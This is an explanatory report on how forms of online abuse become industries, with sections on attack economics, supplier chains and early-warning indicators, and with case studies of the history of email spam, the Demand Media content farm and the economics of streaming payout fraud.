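# Early signs that a new form of AI abuse is becoming an industry

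## What industrialised abuse means and what counts as an early signal

Industrialised abuse is the misuse of a technology as a large-scale business. Email spam is the best-known example, and others are robocalls and networks of hijacked computers. In the 1990s a spammer usually ran the whole operation, from sending the messages to storing and shipping the goods. By the 2010s a dozen separate parties might each handle one part of that work, according to *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015), a survey of research on the online criminal economy.

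Most new misuses never become industries. Thomas and colleagues describe criminals who constantly try new business ideas, most of which fail, while the few that earn serious money attract competitors. AI has added new candidates: apps that turn ordinary photographs of real people into nude images, chatbot-assisted scams, the resale of access to AI models, and network break-ins that AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions with tools) perform with little human direction. The practical problem is to identify early which of them will grow.

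A misuse counts as industrialised when it passes three tests:

- its cost per target falls as volume grows;
- separate suppliers sell its parts, so that no abuser has to master all of them;
- it resumes after enforcement, whether under the same operators or new ones.

An abuse operation can recover quickly from a takedown. Thomas and colleagues report that the operators of the MegaD botnet, a network of hijacked computers, had it running normally again within a month.

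An isolated incident fails these tests however bad it is. The attack on the journalist Matt Honan, for example, did him great harm but did not create a business for anyone. The attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped his devices. Honan guessed that they could easily have emptied his bank account too. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016) says this is almost certainly wrong, because turning access into money is much harder than getting access.

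A type of misuse can also be frequent without being industrialised. In the "Stuck in London" scam, a criminal takes over someone's account and asks the victim's friends for money, pretending to be stranded abroad. The scam was common enough that researchers estimated its worldwide revenue at $10 million, but a person has to carry out each attempt, so the thousandth takes about as much work as the first. A rising number of cases is therefore weak evidence of industrialisation on its own.

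Fake antivirus software is harder to classify. Criminals frightened people into paying for a useless program and took in about $130 million between 2008 and 2010. Independent promoters spread the software for a commission. In 2011 police, banks and researchers froze the payments and dismantled a botnet that distributed it, and the trade stopped abruptly. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, took its place over the next two years. The sale of fake antivirus software did not meet the test of resuming after enforcement, although the wider business of making money from infected computers did.

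### Scalable and targeted attacks

The cost test comes from a distinction that Herley drew in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). He wanted to explain why only a small fraction of the nearly two billion internet users came to harm each year, even though many were careless about security. He argued that most of them are not worth attacking by hand.

In a scalable attack, total cost grows more slowly than the number of people attacked. In a targeted attack, each victim takes separate effort, so total cost grows in proportion to the number of victims. Doubling the number of people attacked doubles the reward in both cases, so the profit of a scalable attack more than doubles. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) reports a talk in which Herley concluded that with a scalable attack "you attack everyone as often as possible."

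A mass attack can reach far more people than a targeted one for the same money. Herley took a documented spam campaign of 350 million emails that earned about $2,800 and assumed that it just broke even. An attacker who spent one hour of minimum-wage work on each target could reach 386 people for the same money. To earn more than the spammer, the targeted attacker must succeed far more often, take far more from each victim, or both. For example, if the spammer reaches 10,000 times as many people and the targeted attacker takes 1,000 times as much from each victim, the targeted attacker's success rate must also be more than ten times higher.

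Tailored messages do succeed more often. In one experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving up passwords) and 72% fell for one tailored to them. But that 4.5-fold gain is far smaller than the difference in how many people each kind of attack can reach. Herley calculated that tailoring the spam campaign's emails would have paid only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each one, which in 2010 was too little to cover any human effort.

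Targeted attackers therefore look for the rich, and they need wealth to be concentrated and visible from outside. Finding such people is itself expensive. Herley's later paper gives an example in which one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. The attacker then has to find an observable trait that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else.

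Many frauds mix the two types. The "Nigerian prince" scam starts with scalable mass email and continues with weeks of non-scalable correspondence. Herley classed any attack that cannot run fully automatically as non-scalable, and by that standard only a minority of attack types are scalable.

Language models put this boundary in doubt. Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026), in *Attack Once, Compromise All?*, remark that Herley's view of personalisation as unprofitable may no longer hold now that AI can do the personalising. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that attackers have always had to choose between breadth and depth, and that language models may let them have both by adapting an attack to each victim without a person's involvement. How cheap the model has to be depends on what the abuser stands to earn. A tailored message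 costing one cent would still have been 500 times too expensive for the spam campaign above, but it would be a small expense for a fraud that takes hundreds of dollars from each victim.

### The break-even formula

A single formula covers both kinds of attack:

profit = N(pv − c) − F

N is the number of attempts, p is the conversion rate (the share of attempts that end in a payment), v is the value of each success, c is the cost of each attempt, and F is the fixed setup cost, which the abuser pays once no matter how many people the operation reaches.

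Take an invented example and ignore F. A scam brings in $500 from each victim who pays. If a human caller spends $5 of labour on each target, the scam breaks even when c = pv, that is, when p is 5/500, or one success in 100 tries. If software does the same work for one cent, p can fall to 0.01/500, or one success in 50,000. Nothing about the victims or the story has changed, and yet the scam now pays with an audience that is 500 times less responsive. (Real rates can be lower still: Herley cites pharmacy spam that made roughly one sale per twelve million emails.)

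Putting F back in gives an average cost per target of c + F/N. This falls as N grows, and it falls fastest when setup is expensive and each further attempt is nearly free. Some abusers also need scale to survive, because even when pv exceeds c, they must make F/(pv − c) attempts to recover F. Carlini and colleagues use a similar model for software attacks. Finding a flaw in a program with 10,000 users costs less than finding one in a program with ten million, but not 1,000 times less, so criminals have mostly left small programs alone.

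Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron for passwords, once with a conventional scanning tool and once with a language model. The model found more than 600, about twice as many as the tool, and over 95% of its finds were correct, against just under 70% for the tool. The model cost $60 to $100 to run, and the tool cost $1.50. On those figures, the model would be more profitable for any criminal who could get more than 40 cents for a password, if sorting out the false finds cost nothing. Carlini and colleagues expect falling prices to make more attacks profitable. They add that a model's mistakes matter less to criminals than to honest businesses. In their example, if one attempt in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the criminal loses only a tenth of the takings.

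The formula has limits because its costs must cover finding victims and collecting the money as well as making contact, and those steps may not scale together. In Herley's example of bank fraud, stealing passwords is easy to automate, but banks reverse suspicious transfers. Thieves therefore need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and forward it by a route that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, so the size of the business depends on the supply of mules rather than passwords.

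### Profit centres and support centres

An abuser who cannot scale a step may be able to buy it from someone else. Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, connect the industrialisation of the illicit economy with this kind of shared infrastructure. Thomas and colleagues divide the underground economy into profit centres, which bring in money from victims and institutions outside it, and support centres, which sell resources to other criminals. Fake antivirus is a profit centre, and a service that sells fake accounts is a support centre. Support centres depend on money from profit centres, so they cannot last unless some fraud or illegal sale is bringing it in.

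Their main illustration is a spammer who wants to sell imitation designer handbags on Twitter. The spammer starts by buying fake accounts in bulk. The account seller has suppliers too. One provides internet addresses that get round Twitter's blocklists, another employs people to solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs), and a third answers verification texts using foreign SIM cards. The spammer then posts links to a site whose web address and hosting come from further suppliers. An affiliate programme, which pays promoters such as the spammer a commission on each sale, takes the order, arranges the card payment and has an illegal manufacturer deliver the bag.

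This sequence, from reaching a target to collecting the money, is the value chain. Dividing it among specialists changes the terms of the formula. Renting tools replaces much of F. Thomas and colleagues found criminals offering Blackhole, a kit for infecting the computers of people who visit a web page, for $50 a day or $700 for three months, so newcomers no longer had to find software flaws themselves. Commission shifts risk to promoters, because an affiliate programme that pays only for sales can sign up thousands of them even if most sell little or nothing. When many interchangeable sellers offer a step ready-made, that step has become a commodity, and anyone with a little money can enter the trade.

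Dependence on suppliers also creates choke points, steps that many abusers share and few suppliers provide, so blocking one affects all the abusers who rely on it. Thomas and colleagues decline to rank any one kind of intervention above the others, but they count the banks that process criminals' card payments among the most fragile choke points, because criminals can replace a lost web address far more easily than a lost bank.

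Researchers see only part of this market, because cautious criminals avoid open forums and groups that do everything themselves post no advertisements. Thomas and colleagues also left open how much criminals bought these services rather than building their own.

### Leading and lagging indicators

The formula and the supply chain both give a forecaster things to measure, and it matters when each of them changes. A leading indicator is a measurable sign that changes before the volume of abuse rises. A lagging indicator, such as complaints or reported losses, changes only after the harm has spread. Lead time is the time between a signal's first appearance and the rise in volume. Weather forecasters use the term similarly. Brooks and Correia (2016) define it for tornado warnings as the time between the issue of the warning and the tornado.

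Forecasters can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a signal that no rise follows. A missed signal is a rise that nobody was warned of, either because nothing measurable changed beforehand or because nobody was measuring what did. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. *Leading indicators of currency crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1997) gave each economic indicator a threshold, set to balance false signals against missed crises, and counted a reading beyond it as a warning of a crisis within 24 months.

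To be useful, a signal must be reliable as well as early. *Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000) scored indicators against 87 currency crises. The gap between domestic and foreign interest rates gave a warning before 86% of them, but a crisis was no more likely after its warnings than at any other time. The real exchange rate, a measure of how expensive a country's currency is, was a far better indicator. It gave a warning before only 58% of the crises, but a crisis followed 62% of its warnings, compared with a background rate of about 27%.

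Lead time is also a separate measure. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the US National Weather Service met its goal for false tornado alarms in nine of twelve years but consistently fell short of its goals for detection and lead time.

False alarms are the bigger danger when the event is rare, as industrialisation is. Suppose, for illustration, that five of every 100 new misuses become industries, and that a certain signal precedes all five but also appears in 19 of the other 95. A forecaster who trusted it would give 24 warnings and be wrong 19 times. Researchers can find lead times and missed signals in a history of abuses that grew, but to calculate a false-alarm rate they also need records of misuses that did not grow, which few people have any reason to keep.

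Dating the rise involves judgement too. Reinhart and colleagues faced the same problem with banking crises, where someone has to decide when distress becomes a crisis. Abuse seldom has a clear starting date either, and moving that date by six months changes every lead time by the same amount.

Herley's work suggests looking for early signals in the preparation for an attack, such as falling costs per attempt, new suppliers and recruitment of promoters. Scalable attacks are conspicuous because nobody can reach millions of people unnoticed, but by the time millions have received the message, the volume has already risen. Thomas and colleagues propose four measures of whether a crackdown has worked, which can also serve as indicators: total revenue, the price of support services, how easily criminals can replace what they lose, and how long a purchased resource stays useful. Revenue is a late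 signal almost by definition. Prices might change earlier, though an advertised price is poor evidence of a sale. Thomas and colleagues found that the main CAPTCHA-solving services charged $1 to $2 per thousand while others asked more than $20, and they warn that many underground shops are themselves scams.

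## Email spam

Commercial spam began outside email. On 12 April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, who ran an immigration law firm in Phoenix, Arizona, advertised on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. They offered help entering the US government's lottery for green cards, which give foreigners permanent residence. They posted a separate copy in each group (5,500 or more, according to the online timeline History of Information), so people who read several groups saw it several times. They charged $95 a person, according to a 1994 news report in the Fun_People Archive, but Techdirt points out that anyone could enter by sending in a postcard with a name and address.

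According to an encyclopedia article on the first major commercial spam campaign on Usenet, Canter and Siegel's internet provider received so many complaints that its mail servers kept crashing, and it cut them off. The couple advertised again in June, in 1,000 groups, and this time a programmer wrote software that deleted the messages within minutes. More tellingly, the article says they founded a company called Cybersell on 5 May 1994, less than a month after their first posting, and in February 1995 it began posting advertisements in bulk for paying clients. Canter recalled making $100,000 to $200,000 from the green card campaign, which at $95 per customer would mean roughly 1,050 to 2,100 customers.

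By early 1995, an observer could have seen mass advertising at almost no cost, a sender who came back after losing his provider, and a support service for other advertisers. But all of it came from one married couple, so a forecast based on it would have been little more than a guess.

### Bulk mailers and their suppliers

Better evidence came in 1998 from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. In autumn 1997, the agency had opened a mailbox and asked the public to forward their spam to it. By July 1998 it held more than 250,000 messages and was receiving 1,000 to 1,500 a day, according to an FTC speech that month. The agency used these messages to publish a "dirty dozen" list of the most common spam scams.

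Offers to help people become spammers were second on the list. The agency's consumer alert, preserved in FindLaw's *Federal Trade Commission Names Its Dirty Dozen*, describes people who sold email addresses by the million, sold software that automated the sending, or offered to send the emails themselves. An FTC feature for consumers explains that brokers gathered the addresses from newsgroups, chat rooms, websites and membership directories. So by mid-1998 a newcomer could buy everything needed to reach a target.

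This was a weaker signal than it looks in hindsight. The FTC treated the offers as frauds on the people who bought them, and warned that the address lists were of poor quality. Nobody could tell from the advertisements alone whether the sellers were equipping a new trade or only defrauding people who hoped to get rich. The FTC also wrote to more than 1,000 spammers identified from the mailbox, and found that many were copying others and did not know that the law applied to them. Amateurs can be expected in a business that is cheap to enter, so their numbers do not prove that the business was profitable.

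Serious bulk mailers also needed an internet provider that would ignore complaints, because bulk mail broke most providers' terms of service in 1998. The business of serving them is harder to date than the sale of lists and software. The evidence here on the hosting companies best known for tolerating spammers, McColo and Triple Fiber Network, begins only with their shutdowns in 2008 and 2009.

Spam's cost advantage was clear before the surge. The FTC (2001) told the Senate in April 2001 that the costs of postal and telephone marketing may limit their use, and that spam has no such costs. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) later reported that direct mail cost $250 to $1,000 per thousand recipients, while hired spammers charged a little under $80 per million. Even at the low end of that range, direct mail cost about 3,000 times as much per recipient.

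### The surge, and what an observer could see in 2001

Two sets of figures show the rise in spam volume. The first comes from Brightmail, a San Francisco company that sold spam filters. ClickZ's *Brightmail 4.0 Cracks Down on Spam* explains that the company kept dummy mailboxes at internet providers and that, because these never sent any mail, everything they received was unsolicited. Brightmail used them to count "attacks", or separate mass mailings, and also published spam's share of the email it filtered. The second is the daily count of messages forwarded to the FTC.

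| Date | Spam share of email (Brightmail) | Attacks per month (Brightmail) | Messages per day (FTC mailbox) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1998 | – | – | 1,000–1,500 |
| April 2001 | 7% | – | 10,000 |
| September 2001 | – | 1.4 million | – |
| April 2002 | – | 4.3 million | over 47,000 (2002 average) |
| January 2003 | – | 6.1 million | – |
| April 2003 | 46% | – | over 130,000 |
| June 2003 | 48% | 7.7 million | – |
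| January 2004 | 60% | – | – |

The shares for 2001 and June 2003 come from ClickZ's *The Deadly Duo* (2003). Those for April 2003 and January 2004 come from InternetNews (2004), which reported that 51 billion of the 85 billion emails Brightmail filtered in January 2004 were spam. The later mailbox counts come from the FTC chairman's opening remarks at the agency's spam forum (FTC, 2003).

Brightmail's 2001 figure for spam's share of email, seven per cent, was of little use to an observer at the time, because it looked small and there were no earlier figures to compare it with. The attack counts were more useful, but the company's monthly graph of them began only in May 2001, according to Out-Law (2002). Anyone following the graph would have seen the surge as it happened, from 1.4 million attacks in September 2001 to two million in December and 4.3 million the next April. It could not have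 given any warning, because the rise began within months of its first entry.

Brightmail's levels should be treated with caution too. A single attack might contain several million messages, according to Information Age's *Spam accounts for 40% of email, claims Brightmail* (2003), so a count of attacks is not a count of emails. Brightmail also sold spam filters, so it had a commercial interest in the figures. MessageLabs, a British competitor, put spam at 17% of email in September 2002, according to Pinsent Masons' *17 of e mail is spam* (2002). InternetNews' *Spam Under the Tree* (2002) reported that Brightmail blocked 40% of the messages it scanned in the month after Thanksgiving that year, or 16 billion of 40 billion. The three months between the figures do not explain the gap, because Brightmail's own attack count rose by only 12% from September to December. The companies had different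 customers and probably different definitions. They did agree on the direction of the trend, which a forecaster could have relied on.

The FTC mailbox had the longer history. Its daily count grew about eightfold between July 1998 and April 2001, roughly doubling every year. At that pace, the mailbox would have received about 40,000 messages a day by spring 2003, but it received more than 130,000. In 2001, the series showed steady growth and no sign that it was about to speed up. The count also depended on people's willingness to forward spam, and the FTC had been advertising the address, so a sceptic could have attributed the increase to publicity. The agency could not easily have checked, because staff could search only the most recent six months of messages and, in April 2001, had only just arranged to buy software that could look for trends.

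Senator Conrad Burns, who had spent years trying to pass a spam law, told the 2003 forum that four or five years earlier "nobody really thought that this was a very serious problem."

Late 2001 is the most defensible starting date for the surge, because the attack count then turned sharply upward and annual growth in the FTC's count rose from about twofold to more than fourfold. But Brightmail said in February 2004 that spam had been 7% of email two years before, according to iTnews' *Spam hits new heights in February*, which would put the low point in early 2002. If the FTC's slower growth is counted as part of the rise, the surge could instead start in 1998, and the sale of lists and software would then give no lead time.

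Spam's growth was easy to forecast once it was under way. MessageLabs predicted in December 2002 that spam would outnumber legitimate email around July 2003, and that month Brightmail measured spam at 50% of email. The first US federal spam law, the CAN-SPAM Act, took effect in January 2004, when Brightmail's figure was 60%, and the figure rose to 62% the next month.

### Open relays and hijacked computers

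The number of open relays was a misleading indicator throughout the surge in spam. An open relay is a mail server that will pass on messages for anyone. Spammers used other people's relays to hide their tracks and shift the cost of delivery onto the owners. Paul Hoffman of the Internet Mail Consortium, a trade association, measured how common open relays were by trying to send a test message through 500 randomly chosen servers, and he repeated the test four times. His message got through on 51.8% of servers in January 1998, 36.4% that July, 17.6% in July 1999 and 6.4% in January 2001. By August 2002 it got through on only two of the 500. In *Allowing Relaying in SMTP*, Hoffman (2002) concluded that the amount of spam did not depend on the number of open relays, because spam had risen sharply while relays disappeared.

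Hoffman sampled the servers of people on his own organisation's mailing lists, who may have been more careful than most. But LinuxSecurity's *open relay spam is dying out* reports a similar trend from the security firm NTA Monitor, which found that 91% of the servers it tested in 1997 were open relays, compared with only 1% of British corporate servers some years later.

Spammers switched from open relays to ordinary people's infected computers. Kanich and colleagues trace the change to blacklists, which let mail servers refuse messages from internet addresses with a record of spamming. Spammers then needed senders with clean records, and infected computers provided them. By October 2003, MessageLabs estimated that 70% of spam came from hijacked computers, according to Pew Research Center's *Spam*. A forecaster who tracked open relays as a vital supply would have wrongly predicted that spam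 was about to become harder to send. The price of getting a million messages sent, by any route, would have been a better indicator, but nobody seems to have published it regularly.

### What one campaign earned

For years nobody outside the trade knew how often spam led to a sale. Kanich and colleagues found out in 2008 by infiltrating a botnet called Storm. A few master servers issued instructions, a middle layer of infected machines relayed them, and "worker" machines sent the emails. The researchers ran eight relay machines of their own. When instructions passed through, they replaced the spammers' web links with links to harmless copies they had built of the spammers' sites. They added no spam, because Storm would have sent the same emails to the same people without them.

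The main campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Over 26 days in March and April 2008, this happened to its emails:

- the workers received 347.6 million addresses to write to;
- mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of the messages, or 24%;
- 10,522 people visited the site;
- 28 tried to buy something, all but one of them a "male-enhancement" product.

The site returned an error at checkout, and the researchers counted each attempted purchase as a sale. The orders came to $2,731.88, and about one in 12.5 million emails led to an order. Storm also sent emails meant to trick people into installing its own software, and between one in 178,000 and one in 265,000 of these led to an infection.

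In the break-even formula, profit = N(pv − c) − F, N is 347.6 million emails and p is 28 divided by N. The average order was about $98, but a spammer working on commission kept only about half, so v is about $49. Each email therefore earned pv = $0.0000039, or $3.93 per million, while hired delivery cost about $80 per million. A spammer who paid that price would have lost about $26,000 before fixed costs, and would have needed delivery at about a twentieth of the price to break even.

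Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues suspected its owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves. The pharmacy campaign used address lists with nearly the same mix of email providers as the campaigns that spread Storm's own software, which only the owners could have run. Their c was close to zero and their main expense was F, which the researchers guessed was the wages of two or three good programmers. The researchers estimated they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the full pharmacy campaign might have brought in $3.5 million a year, half of it for the spammer.

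Kanich and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is fragile. It scales up from 28 sales in one campaign, and chance alone could plausibly have made the number anything from about 19 to 40. Conversion rates may also have been much higher in earlier years. The researchers cite a 2003 newspaper investigation of a spammer selling herbal stimulants who reportedly achieved a rate of 0.00036, more than 4,000 times Storm's. At that rate, a spammer paying $80 per million emails would have broken even by making 22 cents a sale before mailing costs. If the figure is even roughly right, it helps to explain why so many people took up spamming before 2003.

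Kanich and colleagues found their result somewhat reassuring. In 2008 the market for hired spam delivery was not yet large or efficient enough to bring prices down, so profitable spamming still seemed to need a team that could handle every part of the work. Evidence from two years later suggests that this was changing.

### Cutwail, a botnet for rent

In August 2010, researchers identified 30 servers that controlled Cutwail, one of the largest spam botnets, and asked their hosting companies to take them offline. More than 20 went down, and some hosts gave the researchers access to 16 servers. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, describes what was on those 16.

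Cutwail's operators mostly rented the botnet out. Clients set up their campaigns on a web page in Russian or English, where they chose the message, address list, sending speed and start time. The software ran each draft through SpamAssassin, a widely used free spam filter, and the client could adjust the wording until the draft got past it. Clients also had an instruction manual and a support team. One client rented at least eight separate installations. The renters used Cutwail mainly for phishing and spreading malicious software, and only two installations advertised pharmacies.

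Between 30 July and 25 August 2010, mail servers accepted 87.7 billion of Cutwail's emails. In records going back to June 2009, they had accepted 517 billion out of 1.7 trillion attempts, a delivery rate of 30%. The researchers had recovered only half to two-thirds of Cutwail's active servers, so the true totals were higher. Blacklists caught three-quarters of the infected machines within six hours of their coming online, so the operators had to keep replacing them and could buy more on the market for infected computers.

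The researchers also obtained a copy of Spamdot.biz, a private forum where spammers traded and sellers commonly offered a free trial. Small orders of spam cost $100 to $500 per million emails, no cheaper than in 2008. But a botnet able to send 100 million emails a day rented for $10,000 a month. At full capacity, this cost $3.33 per million emails, just under the $3.93 in commission that Storm's pharmacy emails earned. A renter who matched Storm's results would have earned about $11,800 a month in commission and kept $1,800. Because these figures come from two botnets in different years, they show only that bulk rental had brought spam close to break-even for people who owned no botnet.

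Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that the Cutwail operators had made $1.7 million to $4.2 million in profit since June 2009. They based the estimate on the forum's advertised prices, so it is not separate evidence that clients paid those prices.

### The banks behind the goods

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied what happened after someone clicked a link in spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), they collected 968.9 million web addresses from spam between August and October 2010. Their software visited a sample that covered the sites behind 98% of the addresses and grouped the shops by design. They concentrated on medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and found that 45 affiliate programmes or shop brands were behind nearly all of this trade. They then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards. Of these, 76 were authorised and 56 went through, and all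 but seven of those 56 orders arrived.

One of these sales shows how many suppliers a single order could need. A botnet called Grum delivered the email on 27 October 2010. A Russian company had registered the shop's web address nine days earlier, a computer in China directed visitors to it, and a machine in Brazil hosted the site. The payment page was in Turkey and the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the tablets came by post from Chennai in India.

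Most of these steps were concentrated among a few companies. One Russian registrar had sold nearly 40% of the web addresses, weighted by how much spam advertised them. Payment was even more concentrated. Thirteen banks handled all the purchases, and three of them, in Azerbaijan, St Kitts and Latvia, handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods.

The banks were a choke point because they were few and slow to replace. Spammers could buy a new web address for under a dollar and rent hosting from companies that ignored complaints for $30 a month. A new merchant account, which a shop needs to take cards, took days or weeks of paperwork. The quickest intermediaries that Levchenko and colleagues could find needed at least five days and held back part of the takings. They therefore proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to banks on a blacklist. A few test purchases could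 keep the list up to date faster than spammers could open accounts. Card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way.

Their follow-up orders give some reason for doubt. Only one new bank appeared over the next four months, which fits the idea that willing banks were scarce. But three of the largest affiliate programmes, with nearly 59% of the spam volume in the sample, all moved to that bank from their old one around 25 January 2011. It is not known how long they had prepared, but the move shows that big programmes could change banks together. The proposal also assumed that sellers would go on labelling their sales honestly as medicines or software. Most did in 2010, probably because Visa fined banks for false labels, but a blacklist would have given sellers a new reason to mislabel their sales.

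### What takedowns achieved

The Cutwail botnet survived a series of attacks on its suppliers. McColo, a company that hosted control servers for spammers, went offline in 2008. In May 2009, Cutwail was sending an estimated 46.5% of the world's spam. The FTC shut down another supplier, Triple Fiber Network, later that year, and the security firm FireEye moved against Cutwail in 2010, which reduced spam for several weeks. By that summer, Cutwail was again sending billions of messages a day.

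The August 2010 operation sharply reduced the spam sent by the Cutwail botnet, according to Stone-Gross and colleagues. They also cite a report from the security company Symantec with "No Effect on Spam Levels" in its headline. Both can be true, since other botnets were also sending spam. Symantec estimated that more than 89% of all email in 2010 was spam.

### Dated signals

Taking late 2001 as the start of the surge, the signals fall as follows.

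- April 1994 to February 1995, before: a mass advertiser returns after losing its provider, then sells mass posting to clients.
- July 1998, before: sellers offer address lists, sending software and delivery as separate products.
- January 1998 to August 2002, before and during: open relays fall from 52% of tested servers to under 1%. This signal misled.
- July 1998 to April 2001, before: the FTC mailbox grows from 1,000–1,500 messages a day to 10,000.
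- April 2001, before: the FTC tells senators that cost does not limit spam as it limits other marketing.
- September 2001 to April 2002, during: Brightmail's monthly attack count triples.
- October 2003, during: hijacked computers send an estimated 70% of spam.
- 2008 and 2009, after: McColo and Triple Fiber Network, which hosted spammers' servers, go offline.
- 2010, after: researchers document botnet rental with a manual and support staff, and find three banks behind 95% of the goods they studied.

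## Content farms, from cheap articles to AI-generated songs

A content farm publishes large numbers of cheap articles, videos or songs and collects a small payment each time someone views or plays one. Unlike spammers, who had to send their messages to people, a content farm relies on a search engine or recommendation system to bring the audience, so most of its costs go into making the items.

Content farms rely on platforms that share advertising or subscription revenue with whoever supplies the content, paying by the view, click or play. The producer finds out what people search for and makes items to match. Each item earns very little, so the producer cuts the cost of making one below what it will probably earn, then makes as many as possible. In the break-even formula, N is now the number of items, c is the cost of making one, and pv is the average item's lifetime earnings.

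Much of this is legal. Whether a content farm counts as abuse depends mainly on the rules of the platform that sends it traffic, and those rules change.

### Demand Media

The best-documented content farm is Demand Media, founded in 2006 in Santa Monica, California, whose main site was eHow, a library of short how-to guides. According to the company's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to regulators for 2011, software analysed search queries and user behaviour to find subjects that people wanted to read about and advertisers would pay for. Some freelancers turned the software's suggestions into titles, and others claimed the titles and wrote the articles. Editors then checked the copy and the facts, and a program checked for plagiarism. The company aimed to produce only items with a predicted return above a set minimum. According to Poynter, a journalism institute, Demand Media cut the cost of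 an article to what advertisers would pay, whereas most publishers look for advertising to cover what an article costs.

Demand Media's writers earned $15 to $20 per story on average, according to Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media, its writers not so much* (2011). In the Los Angeles Times' *The Writing Life* (2010), one of them compared the work to a job at McDonald's, "but for writers", and admitted it was addictive. The freelancers produced more than 5,700 articles and videos a day in the second quarter of 2010, according to CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*. At $15 an item, that output would have cost about $31 million a year.

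Demand Media's revenue was much larger, at $198.5 million in 2009 and $253 million in 2010, but part of it came from selling internet domain names. Advertising brought in only 48% of its 2010 revenue.

It is less clear whether the articles made money. Columbia Journalism Review's *In Demand* reported that the company lost $22 million in 2009 but projected a return of $1.58 on every dollar it spent on articles in the third quarter of 2008. The projection assumed that people would keep finding the articles for years. The company made the same assumption in its accounts, where it spread the cost of each article over five years. Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) said no other online publisher seemed to do this. The method made current losses look smaller, and the US securities regulator questioned it.

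In 2011, Google searches led to 54% of eHow's page views, and advertising and other deals with Google supplied 33% of Demand Media's total revenue. Google was a choke point, like the three banks that handled payments for spam-advertised goods, but it also earned money from the pages.

### Warnings before Google acted

Most of the model was public knowledge. MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010) noted that About.com and Weblogs Inc. had already built content around popular search terms, and that start-ups were copying Demand Media. RealClearMarkets' *Demand Media's Planet of the Algorithms* (2011) reported that Yahoo and AOL were also trying versions of the model by January 2011, and put Demand Media's freelance workforce at 13,000.

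Complaints about search results had begun earlier. Poynter (2010) traced them to articles on the technology site ReadWriteWeb in August and December 2009. It also quoted the blogger Paul Kedrosky, who had been searching for information about dishwashers and accused content producers of "using Google against itself". These complaints were useful because they came from users who could see the search results getting worse. They came about 18 months before Google's response, but too late to warn of the rise in volume, since Demand Media was already producing thousands of items a day.

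Demand Media's high valuation was evidence that content farming made money at the time, but it was no guide to how long the business would last. Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media IPO prospectus values company at $1.24 billion* (2011) described a company that investors liked and journalists despised. Fortune had warned in December that Google could bury the company's articles. Just before the shares went on sale, Google hinted in a blog post that it would do more about content farms, and Renaissance Capital, a firm that analyses share offerings, noted that the post had become a hot topic. Investors still paid more than the expected price range. The company's value soon passed $2 billion and was briefly higher than that of the New York Times Company, according to TheDomains' *Variety.com Publishes Epic Fail* (2013).

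### The Panda update

On 24 February 2011 Google changed how it ranked pages in the United States, an update it later called Panda. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reports that the change noticeably affected 11.8% of searches. Google had worked on the problem for more than a year, and the update demoted sites that copied others or that it judged to be of little use to readers. Google then compared the results with data from a browser extension that let people block sites they disliked. The update had demoted 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites, although Google had not used the blocking data to design it.

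Yet eHow escaped at first. *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?* (Weintraub, 2011) cited figures from Sistrix, which measures how prominently sites appear in search results. Sistrix's score for eHow rose from 270 to 310 during the change, while a rival content farm, Mahalo, became less prominent. An observer who looked only at the first week would have concluded that Google had strengthened the largest content farm by removing its competitors.

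In the second release, in April, Google extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and began using data on the sites that people blocked. This affected only about 2% more US searches, according to Google (2011), but Demand Media said eHow's traffic began to fall that quarter. In August, Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) announced that Panda would typically affect 6–9% of searches in other languages.

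The damage took time to show. Demand Media reported that the number of visitors its sites got from Google searches fell substantially during 2011, and in October it told its freelancers that it was cutting eHow assignments. Some reports said it cut new titles by more than half. eHow's US visitors fell by about a third, from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. By December 2013 the company was worth roughly a quarter of its peak value. Panda was probably the main cause, though Demand Media also told investors that advertisers were moving money to social media.

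Demand Media was a listed company that broke no law by publishing cheap articles, and it supplied content or software to USA Today and the National Football League. Google began sending it fewer readers, without any involvement from courts or police. In March 2024 Google went further and banned what it calls scaled content abuse, meaning the mass production of pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or software write them. The rule depends on the publisher's purpose, which is harder to measure than the quality of a page. It applies to AI text but doesn't ban all of it.

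### How a payout pool rewards fake listening

Music streaming gave content farms a way to profit from fake plays, which Demand Media did not need. A streaming service generally sets aside a fixed share of its revenue and divides it among rights holders in proportion to their streams. Suppose this pool is $1 million and real listeners play 200 million songs, so each play earns half a cent. A fraudster who adds 10 million fake plays collects about $47,600, and everyone else's income falls by just under 5%. The service still pays out $1 million, and the loss is spread over so many musicians that few would notice it, so complaints are a poor early signal for this kind of fraud.

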